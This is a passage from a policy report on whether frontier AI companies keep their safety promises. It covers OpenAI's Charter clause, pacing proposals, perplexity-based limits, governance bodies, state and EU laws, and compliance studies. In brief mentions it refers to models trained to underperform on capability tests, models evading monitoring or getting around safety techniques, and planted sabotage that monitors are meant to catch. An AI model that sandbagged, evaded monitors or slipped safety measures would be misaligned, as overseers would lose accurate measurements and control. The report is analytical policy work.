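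The condition that a rival come close to AGI "before we do" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the rival must be near AGI while OpenAI is still far from it, so the clause would apply only if there is one clear leader. It could also cover a rival that only looks likely to build AGI first, even with OpenAI just behind. This broader reading fits the clause's purpose better, because a close race leaves the least time for precautions.

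The Charter also doesn't specify whose forecast counts. The people working on a project know the most about its chances, but they might exaggerate them to attract help, or play down their progress to keep OpenAI from getting involved. OpenAI would be estimating from outside, and it would have a strong reason to put the chance at 45% instead of 55% because its whole business would be at stake. Outside forecasters have less to gain, but the AI Futures Project's own methods give dates more than a year apart, a large gap when the window is two years.

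Assistance could mean lending the leader some safety researchers or handing over data centers and model weights. A leader with twice the computing power would probably reach AGI sooner, leaving less time for precautions. If OpenAI stopped training and sent only its safety researchers, the leader could slow down without fear that OpenAI would overtake it. That would serve the clause's purpose, but the leader would have to agree to slow down, and other rivals would still be racing.

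### The clause in late 2026

Some current forecasts seem to satisfy the Charter's trigger. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. That standard is higher than OpenAI's definition of AGI, and the deadline was only about 14 months away, so the group presumably thinks AGI in OpenAI's sense is more likely than not within two years. Amodei's February forecast, about 50% within one to three years, is borderline. Hassabis's October forecast of two to three years begins at the Charter's two-year limit.

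However, these forecasts are about when anyone will build AGI, while the clause is about a particular project's chance of success. Suppose there is a 70% chance that at least one of three equally matched companies, including OpenAI, builds AGI within two years. Each then has about a 23% chance of being first, so if "success" means being first, neither of OpenAI's rivals qualifies. But equally matched companies tend to finish close together, so each might have a 60% chance of building AGI within those two years. If "success" includes building AGI without being first, both rivals qualify, and OpenAI would have to assist two companies that are competing with each other.

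OpenAI also considers itself a leader, so it is unlikely to see a rival it should assist. Brockman believed in September that the company had already reached AGI. The clause probably does not apply yet on the narrow reading, because no rival is clearly ahead. It might apply on the broad reading, but OpenAI has shown no sign of thinking so.

### Whether OpenAI still holds to it

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, after the company's 2025 restructuring. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer company statement dated 26 April, lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman doesn't mention stopping or assisting. In the closest passage, he predicts that OpenAI will sometimes have to hold off until it has solved serious problems together with "other AGI efforts", governments and international bodies.

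This statement is a forecast, whereas the Charter makes a conditional commitment. The statement specifies no trigger, and OpenAI could collaborate with a rival while still competing with it just as hard. But it is broader than the Charter in suggesting that OpenAI might have to hold back its own work regardless of who is ahead.

Altman also promised that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". He did not announce that the company had withdrawn the clause, so either OpenAI still holds to it or the company dropped it without the explanation it had just promised. A short statement from OpenAI would settle which is true. The charitable reading is that the clause remains in force but plays little part in how OpenAI's leaders now plan.

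### Cooperation that already exists

Frontier developers do cooperate, but on a much smaller scale. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit that supports safety research and develops shared practices. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. If one company finds a new jailbreak, for example, the others can check whether it works on their own models. Jailbreaks are well suited to sharing because a company can describe one without revealing how it trains its models. Members share this information mostly in private, so outsiders can't easily tell how much they share.

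OpenAI and Anthropic have also run their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results in August 2025. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of whether models make up facts. A few weeks before publication, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, but said that access for safety testing could continue.

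Neither practice requires a company to slow down. Sharing a jailbreak may take only an afternoon, and the models in the 2025 tests were already on sale.

### Proposals for a shared pace

In July 2026, employees of the frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,386 signatures and warned that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They wanted the option of a slowdown to exist if the world needed it, but did not ask for an immediate one.

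Amodei took up the phrase in September and proposed three steps:

- Embedded evaluators: every frontier developer takes them in, as Anthropic has committed itself to doing, so that others can verify any promise to slow down.
- Democratic coordination: developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as they can, given how hard it is to verify compliance.

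Amodei expects some of the steps to be much harder than others and doesn't insist on taking them in order. According to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026), Altman and Musk quickly supported the essay, Hassabis supported it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties, and that the AI industry can't be relied on to restrain itself. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public sale of shares.

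Amodei's November essay partly answers this objection, because he now wants legislation. He bases his outline on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that a federal law should mostly set minimum requirements, leaving states free to go further, and that a company that complies should still be open to lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care.

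The speed limit, Amodei's proposed legal wait of 60–90 days, is the most concrete part. Meanwhile, Anthropic will try a voluntary version, waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. This conditional commitment specifies an act and a length, though Anthropic decides which models count. Häggström finds the commitment absurdly small. He supposes, optimistically, that there might be six more generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, compared with 12 to 18 months for six waits of 60–90 days.

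OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay, in *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman signed. Downes (2026), under the same title, quotes the proposal's two principles: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and passing each threshold should require showing that sufficient safeguards are in place.

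OpenAI wants these limits even if alignment succeeds, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). For example, a city council can't supervise an AI system well if it can't follow the system's reasoning, even if the system is aligned. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

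Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is accurate about what OpenAI has promised so far, because no one has set a limit. But OpenAI did suggest that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

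OpenAI also leaves it to society to decide how far AI should surpass human intelligence. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), it similarly argued that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI. It admitted that nobody yet knew how to design a mechanism for this, and three years later there still isn't one.

### Perplexity as a measure of capability

Companies that agree on a shared limit must also agree on how to measure it. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training.

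A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave the ones that actually came next probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/16, and the square root of 1/16 is 1/4, which is the model's typical probability for the right token. The perplexity is the inverse, 4. In other words, the model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gave both tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. For a text of *n* tokens whose probabilities were *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the formula is:

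perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. OpenAI measures it on the company's internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The losses in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for newer models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's loss is equivalent to a choice among 2.7 tokens. A model at 0.76, or about 2.1 tokens, began producing important results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68–0.70, or about two tokens.

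Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledges that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thinks the need for shared safety measures is more urgent. He wants developers to promise not to cross common limits until they understand their models' behavior well enough and can monitor it better. Developers would also agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. An invented example of such a promise is "We will not train a model below a loss of 0.70 until outsiders confirm that our monitors catch 99% of planted sabotage."

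Perplexity has two advantages for this purpose. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has kept working as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Researchers can also use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a company could know it was approaching a limit before reaching it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but described three drawbacks. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), includes the figures behind them.

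Kaplan objects that loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5 on an overall capability measure that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly observes, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that OpenAI's pretraining results hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models became far more useful.

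His other objections concern what companies would do once a limit existed. They could avoid it by changing their training in ways that worsened the loss while hardly weakening the model. They would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models than the stage of training being limited. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks that models practice on, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

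Pachocki had asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so he could accept much of this. Kaplan suggests also measuring a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measurements would have caught o3, but companies can manipulate some of them too, for instance by training a model to do badly on a capability test.

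Comparing companies is even harder because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens and has a perplexity of 4, while another splits it into 150 tokens and has a perplexity of 3. The second model looks better, but it had to make more predictions. *The weighted perplexity benchmark* proposes correcting for this by putting both models on the same number of tokens. The second model's perplexity then becomes 3^1.5, or about 5.2, which is worse than 4. The companies would also all have to use the same test text, and OpenAI can hardly give its private source code to competitors.

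A lower perplexity doesn't guarantee more correct answers. Suppose two models each answer two yes-or-no questions. The first gives each right answer a probability of 51%, so it gets both right, with a perplexity of about 1.96. The second gives the right answers 99% and 40%, so it gets only one right, but its perplexity is lower, at about 1.59. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyzes this problem, which arises when a model's confidence grows faster than its accuracy. The problem matters more for choosing between two similar models than for a limit on general capability.

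### Why companies might defect

Even with a perfect measure, each company might do better by breaking the agreement. Suppose companies A and B can share $100 billion in profit. If they work at the same speed, each gets $50 billion. If only one races, it gets $90 billion and the other gets $10 billion. A catastrophe would wipe out all the profit, and the chance of one is 5% if both companies pace themselves, 30% if one races, and 40% if both race. The last column also counts a catastrophe as a further $100 billion loss to each company, because the companies' leaders care about the harm to everyone else.

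| Choice | Chance of catastrophe | Expected profit of A and B, in billions | After counting the wider harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 5% | $47.5 and $47.5 | $42.5 and $42.5 |
| A races, B paces | 30% | $63 and $7 | $33 and −$23 |
| A paces, B races | 30% | $7 and $63 | −$23 and $33 |
| Both race | 40% | $30 and $30 | −$10 and −$10 |

If the companies care only about profit, A should race whatever B does. Racing gets A $63 billion instead of $47.5 billion if B holds back, and $30 billion instead of $7 billion if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and end up with less than if they had both held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither company would have reason to keep a promise to hold back unless breaking it brought a penalty of more than $15.5 billion.

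If the leaders also count the wider harm, A does best by matching B's choice to pace or race. An agreement can then hold without penalties if each company trusts the other enough. With these figures, A should pace only if it is at least 58% sure that B will. The result depends on the assumption that one racing company creates most of the danger by itself, which seems plausible if a single uncontrolled model could cause a catastrophe.

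This is why Amodei begins with verification. A company willing to slow down alongside its rivals will still race if it can't see what they are doing. The problem grows with the number of companies. If six rivals are each 90% likely to keep their word, independently, the chance that all of them do is only 53%. Monitoring model releases would not be enough, since a company could race with models that it uses only in-house.

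### Competition law

Antitrust law is another obstacle. In the United States, competitors generally may not agree to restrict what they produce, and a good motive is no defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the court held that competitors could not justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

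To a judge, an agreement among AI companies to train less capable models could look like an illegal agreement to limit competition. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. OpenAI's old promise to "stop competing with" a rival is worded in almost the worst possible way for antitrust purposes, though the company could perhaps carry it out through a merger that regulators would review.

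Companies have safer options, such as sharing information about vulnerabilities or developing safety standards in public. A company can also adopt a limit by itself, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal. However, a company that publicly invites its competitors to adopt limits together may still attract a regulator's attention. Legislation would remove most of the problem, because companies that obey a law don't need an agreement with one another.

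### China

An American agreement would not bind Chinese developers. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI to shape the rules that govern it. The company attributes part of democracies' advantage in computing power to American export controls on chips.

Suppose an American company has a nine-month lead over a Chinese rival and slows to half speed while the rival continues at full speed. After 18 months, the American company has made nine months' progress and the rival has caught up. The slowdown has added nine months, the same as the original lead. Slowing by a different amount would change how long the rival took to catch up, but not the total time gained. Amodei estimates that the American lead is usually six to twelve months, and he hopes to gain an extra year or two. Unless Chinese developers also slow down, gaining even one year would use up a full twelve-month lead. They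 might slow down somewhat anyway because they learn from American models, and export controls could slow them further.

Amodei says little about international coordination in his November essay, which Lifland considers one of its main faults. Lifland thinks a slowdown must last many years, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably required. He favors an early pause partly to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed because China was determined to race, he would want the United States to resume work as slowly as it could without losing.

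Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* raises a similar objection, that dangers on the scale Amodei describes don't stop at a coalition's borders. It proposes a United Nations process on verification that draws on experience with arms control. Checking training runs would be harder than counting missiles from satellite photographs, though, because a training run looks much like any other work in a data center. The United States and China have taken a smaller step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

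### The race to the top

Amodei's older idea of a race to the top needs no agreement, so it avoids both competition law and diplomacy. It relies on competition for staff, customers and good publicity to spread responsible practices. In recruitment, for example, when candidates join Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice.

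Mowshowitz likes this dynamic but thinks that to lead the race to the top, Anthropic also races to superintelligence, which encourages its competitors to do the same. That might be worthwhile if the practices that spread were good enough to make superintelligence safe. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", so in his view the race speeds up while practices improve only modestly. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate its importance.

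Amodei's best reply is that the race to superintelligence would continue without Anthropic, so the company is responsible only for the improvements it makes. But he also admits that leading has drawbacks and that a company can achieve a lot from behind. These admissions make it harder to justify staying in front, though Anthropic still needs models good enough for rivals to care what it does.

The exchange over perplexity is a small test of Amodei's theory. OpenAI published its losses on 22 November, Mowshowitz and others urged Anthropic to follow, and Kaplan did so 12 days later. This suggests that a good practice can spread quickly and needn't start at the company best known for safety. But publishing a loss curve reveals little to competitors. A rival copying Anthropic's 14-day wait would be much stronger evidence for the theory, because the rival would have to leave its best researcher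 idle for two weeks.

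## Who can hold a company to its word

A promise is morally binding if breaking it would be wrong but nobody can order the company to keep it. It is institutionally binding if a body attached to the company, such as its board, can order the company to keep it, and legally binding if a court or regulator can enforce it or punish a breach. The White House accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no named enforcer. Most safety frameworks also began without an enforcer, but several have since gained one.

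OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival and assist it now falls somewhere between a moral commitment and a legal one. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, those states' chief legal officers, required its new public benefit corporation to adopt the Charter as its principles. 80,000 Hours calls the clause binding. Not For Private Gain is more cautious, because OpenAI did not write the clause into the corporation's certificate of incorporation. An attorney general could probably object if OpenAI quietly dropped the Charter, but would struggle to get a judge to order the company to help Anthropic.

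### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the directors and can remove them. The seven co-founders control the other three seats because they jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, while holders of ordinary shares divide the remaining 49.9% (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Amazon and Google own about 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares carry no general vote. Investors therefore can't vote out Anthropic's directors, whether they want the company to drop an expensive safety promise or keep it.

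The trust's power is mostly indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's IPO filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them. The safety policy gives them a more direct say in one situation, requiring their approval if Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals already create similar risks.

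Even the trust's majority on the board has depended on the trust filling its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that on 7 October 2026, before the company listed its shares, one of the trust's four seats was vacant. The trust's appointees were then three of six directors, and the chief executive could usually break a tie.

Trustees choose their own successors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four current trustees as the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. However, the trust's share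 has no expiry date, while the founders' special share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the arrangement.

The trust has certainly chosen directors, but it is not known to have removed one over safety or to have stopped a release.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's nonprofit has a more direct power, which it can use without first replacing any directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own thresholds would allow the release.

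It is unclear whether the committee would use this power. In November 2025 it had four part-time members and no permanent staff, and the lawyer Tyler Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that they might lack the "intestinal fortitude" to block a product worth billions. The committee's chair is barred from the company's board, but the nonprofit's and company's boards otherwise had the same members. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the nonprofit's warrant for more shares, which has a 15-year deadline, gives it a financial reason to prefer speed.

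The wording on the committee's power to order a halt mentions releases, but the Hugging Face attack happened during an internal test. The committee also reviews how OpenAI develops models, and its power to require safeguards may extend to stopping a training run. Outsiders can't be sure, because a fuller description of its powers is apparently in an unpublished 2024 document. The committee is not known to have blocked a release.

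### What embedded evaluators can do

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators observe models during training, follow the company's decisions, talk to its employees and check whether it is keeping its safety commitments. They can't order a company to do anything.

Six METR employees have worked inside Anthropic since October 2026, with company equipment and access to internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. But it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A company with that power may be able to remove the figure that would have made a report convincing. In November, redactions kept METR from passing on Anthropic's forecasts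 about automated research.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should own none of its shares and should not depend on it. It has engaged SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in the industry's growth. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

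In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

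He is right about the authority. But METR's record shows more independence than its social ties suggest, since it publicly wrote that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the automated-research threshold months before the company reported reaching it. Anthropic also couldn't end the arrangement without people noticing. Evaluators make outsiders more likely to discover a broken promise, but someone else has to impose the penalty.

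### Laws that turn frameworks into duties

Three laws impose penalties or soon will. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using very large amounts of computing power. The EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models sold in Europe, with extra duties for providers of the most capable models.

| Law | Must a company only publish a framework, or also follow it? | Maximum penalty | In force |
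|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow it | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish and follow it | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | From 1 January 2027 |
| European Union, AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks; companies that sign the code of practice also undertake to write and follow a framework | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

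SB 53 requires a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so California's attorney general can now sue a company for breaking a promise that was voluntary in 2023. But the company still writes the framework, including any clauses that release it from its promises. Anthropic's framework, for example, would allow it to go ahead with a model without delay if a close rival was being careless, so doing that would comply with this part of the law. SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law may even encourage this, because a company risks a fine for breaking a strict framework but not for having a lax one.

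The New York law is similar, but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill that barred companies from releasing a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban.

European law goes further, requiring providers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks whatever their own frameworks say. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and companies that sign its safety chapter promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the law.

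The code also requires each signatory to estimate in its framework when it will have a model that reaches the next level of risk, and to explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. The estimate can use time ranges or probabilities. Regulators may therefore receive more complete timeline statements than executives give in interviews, though the company need not publish the framework in full.

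The size of the penalties matters too. A single $1 million fine would hardly deter the company in the earlier example, which gained $200 million by not waiting to repair a dangerous model. The largest European fine for a company with $40 billion in revenue would be $1.2 billion, which would make waiting worthwhile if the chance of paying it was above one in six. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have announced a fine against a frontier developer under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so this deterrent is untested.

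### The attorneys general and Musk

The attorneys general had more influence over OpenAI than any of these laws has visibly had, because the company wanted to restructure and needed them not to object. They obtained 20 conditions, including that the committee can halt releases and that directors must give the mission priority in decisions about safety.

The attorneys general also kept a role for themselves. OpenAI's senior executives must be available to meet their offices at least four times a year, and members of the nonprofit's board twice a year. OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the nonprofit's rights, and they can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to study it. They can sue if OpenAI breaks the conditions, and could also step in if the nonprofit's directors let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. They are not known to have done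 either, but the conditions had already changed the company's structure before anyone went to court.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival, tried to enforce its founding mission in court, accusing Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he asked the court to send $150 billion to a charitable trust and undo OpenAI's for-profit structure. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to agree that he had sued too late, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the case.

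The jury never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission (Michigan Public, 2026). This is a particular problem for promises that a company abandons gradually. Someone who sues at the first sign of change may be unable to prove a breach, but waiting for better proof may mean missing the deadline to sue.

Shareholders can also sue over a public benefit corporation's mission. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its public purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". Under Delaware law, shareholders generally need 2% of the shares to sue over this duty. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, that stake was worth $10 billion. In a listed company, as Anthropic now is, shares worth $2 million are enough if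 that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that was about 24,000 shares. A suit would still be hard to win, because courts rarely overrule informed directors who have no personal interest in a decision.

### When a public statement creates liability

A company can also get into legal trouble for what it says about safety or timelines. Consider three invented statements:

- "Safety is at the heart of everything we do."
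- "We expect to build AGI by 2029."
- "Outsiders tested every model we released this year."

The statement about outside testing is the riskiest, because it is either true or false. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against a company that misleads consumers about something that matters to them, including by breaking its promises. In 2011, the commission accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises. They settled without a fine, but the settlement led to a binding order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it.

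SB 53 is more specific. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's frontier models, and about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Securities law protects investors, and it became much more important for Anthropic when the company sold shares to the public in November 2026. If a prospectus misstates an important fact, buyers can recover losses from the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. For statements made elsewhere, such as in an interview, they generally have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

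Courts usually treat statements like "safety is at the heart of everything we do" as puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. The 2029 forecast also has some protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. A chief executive who predicted AGI by 2029 while the company's researchers were telling him 2040 would be at risk of liability. A 1995 law also protects listed companies' forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings. It does not cover forecasts made in initial public offerings, so Anthropic's later forecasts can have more protection than those in its prospectus.

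Companies therefore have a legal reason to describe risks frankly. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing. In the filing, the company warns that models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warnings of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic also says that insurers, "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be unable to cover a catastrophe.

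These warnings are weaker evidence of sincerity than Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence, because they help protect the company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. But warnings can also create liability. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, a federal appeals court held that warning that something "could" happen can be misleading if it already has. Anthropic reduced this risk by disclosing some problems as current facts, including that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques.

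These rules don't require a company to be careful. A shareholder who loses money after a safety failure may have a claim if the company misled investors, but a member of the public injured by the same failure has to rely on a different law. The rules also give companies a reason to be vague, since "we take safety seriously" creates almost no liability and a promise to let outsiders test every model creates some.

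### The federal bills in December 2026

As of 4 December 2026, the United States had no federal law setting safety duties for frontier developers. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

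Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so they could no longer decide for themselves whether their safeguards were sufficient. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and AI could automate its own research sooner than that, according to some forecasts. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027.

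## Whether the promises have been kept

A company complies with a promise if it does what the promise says whenever the promise applies. The promise's effect is how much it changed what the company would otherwise have done. A company that promises to describe each new model's abilities will almost certainly comply, because the description helps to sell the model, but the promise has probably changed nothing. A promise can also have an effect even if the company breaks it. If a company pledges 20% of its computing power to safety research, provides 10%, and would have provided 2% without the pledge, it has broken the promise, but its safety researchers still have five times as much computing power as they would have had.

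OpenAI kept one of its promises to California's attorney general, but the effect is in doubt. Its nonprofit had a year to appoint another director who did not also sit on the company's board, and it appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the company, says this met the minimum requirement "but not the intent", because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on the company's board.

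Researchers have mostly studied compliance, since outsiders can rarely see what a company would have done without a promise.

### The White House pledges of 2023

The most detailed study is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers the eight pledges that companies made to the Biden White House. The researchers turned the pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offers rewards for reporting flaws. They applied these to the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and to Apple, which joined in July 2024. Two of the researchers independently answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

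Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges fitted the early signatories' existing practices better. If so, their higher scores partly reflect things they would have done anyway.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17%, but its results give 23%, because Palantir is scored 0% in one place and 100% in the other. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws and 35% on red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

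The best result, 92% for marking AI-made sound and images, is misleading because half the companies made no models that produce either and therefore passed automatically. Without those passes, the overall average would be about 50%.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence of action, so the company may still have acted. The scores may understate compliance on security, because a company that protects its model weights well has good reason not to explain how, and only one of the eight pledges was a promise to publish anything. Other scores may be too generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with Thorn, a nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of such abuse.

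### Frameworks after Seoul

It is much easier to check whether a company has published a document. The Seoul signatories promised to publish their frameworks by February 2025. In December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks among the signatories, which by then numbered twenty.

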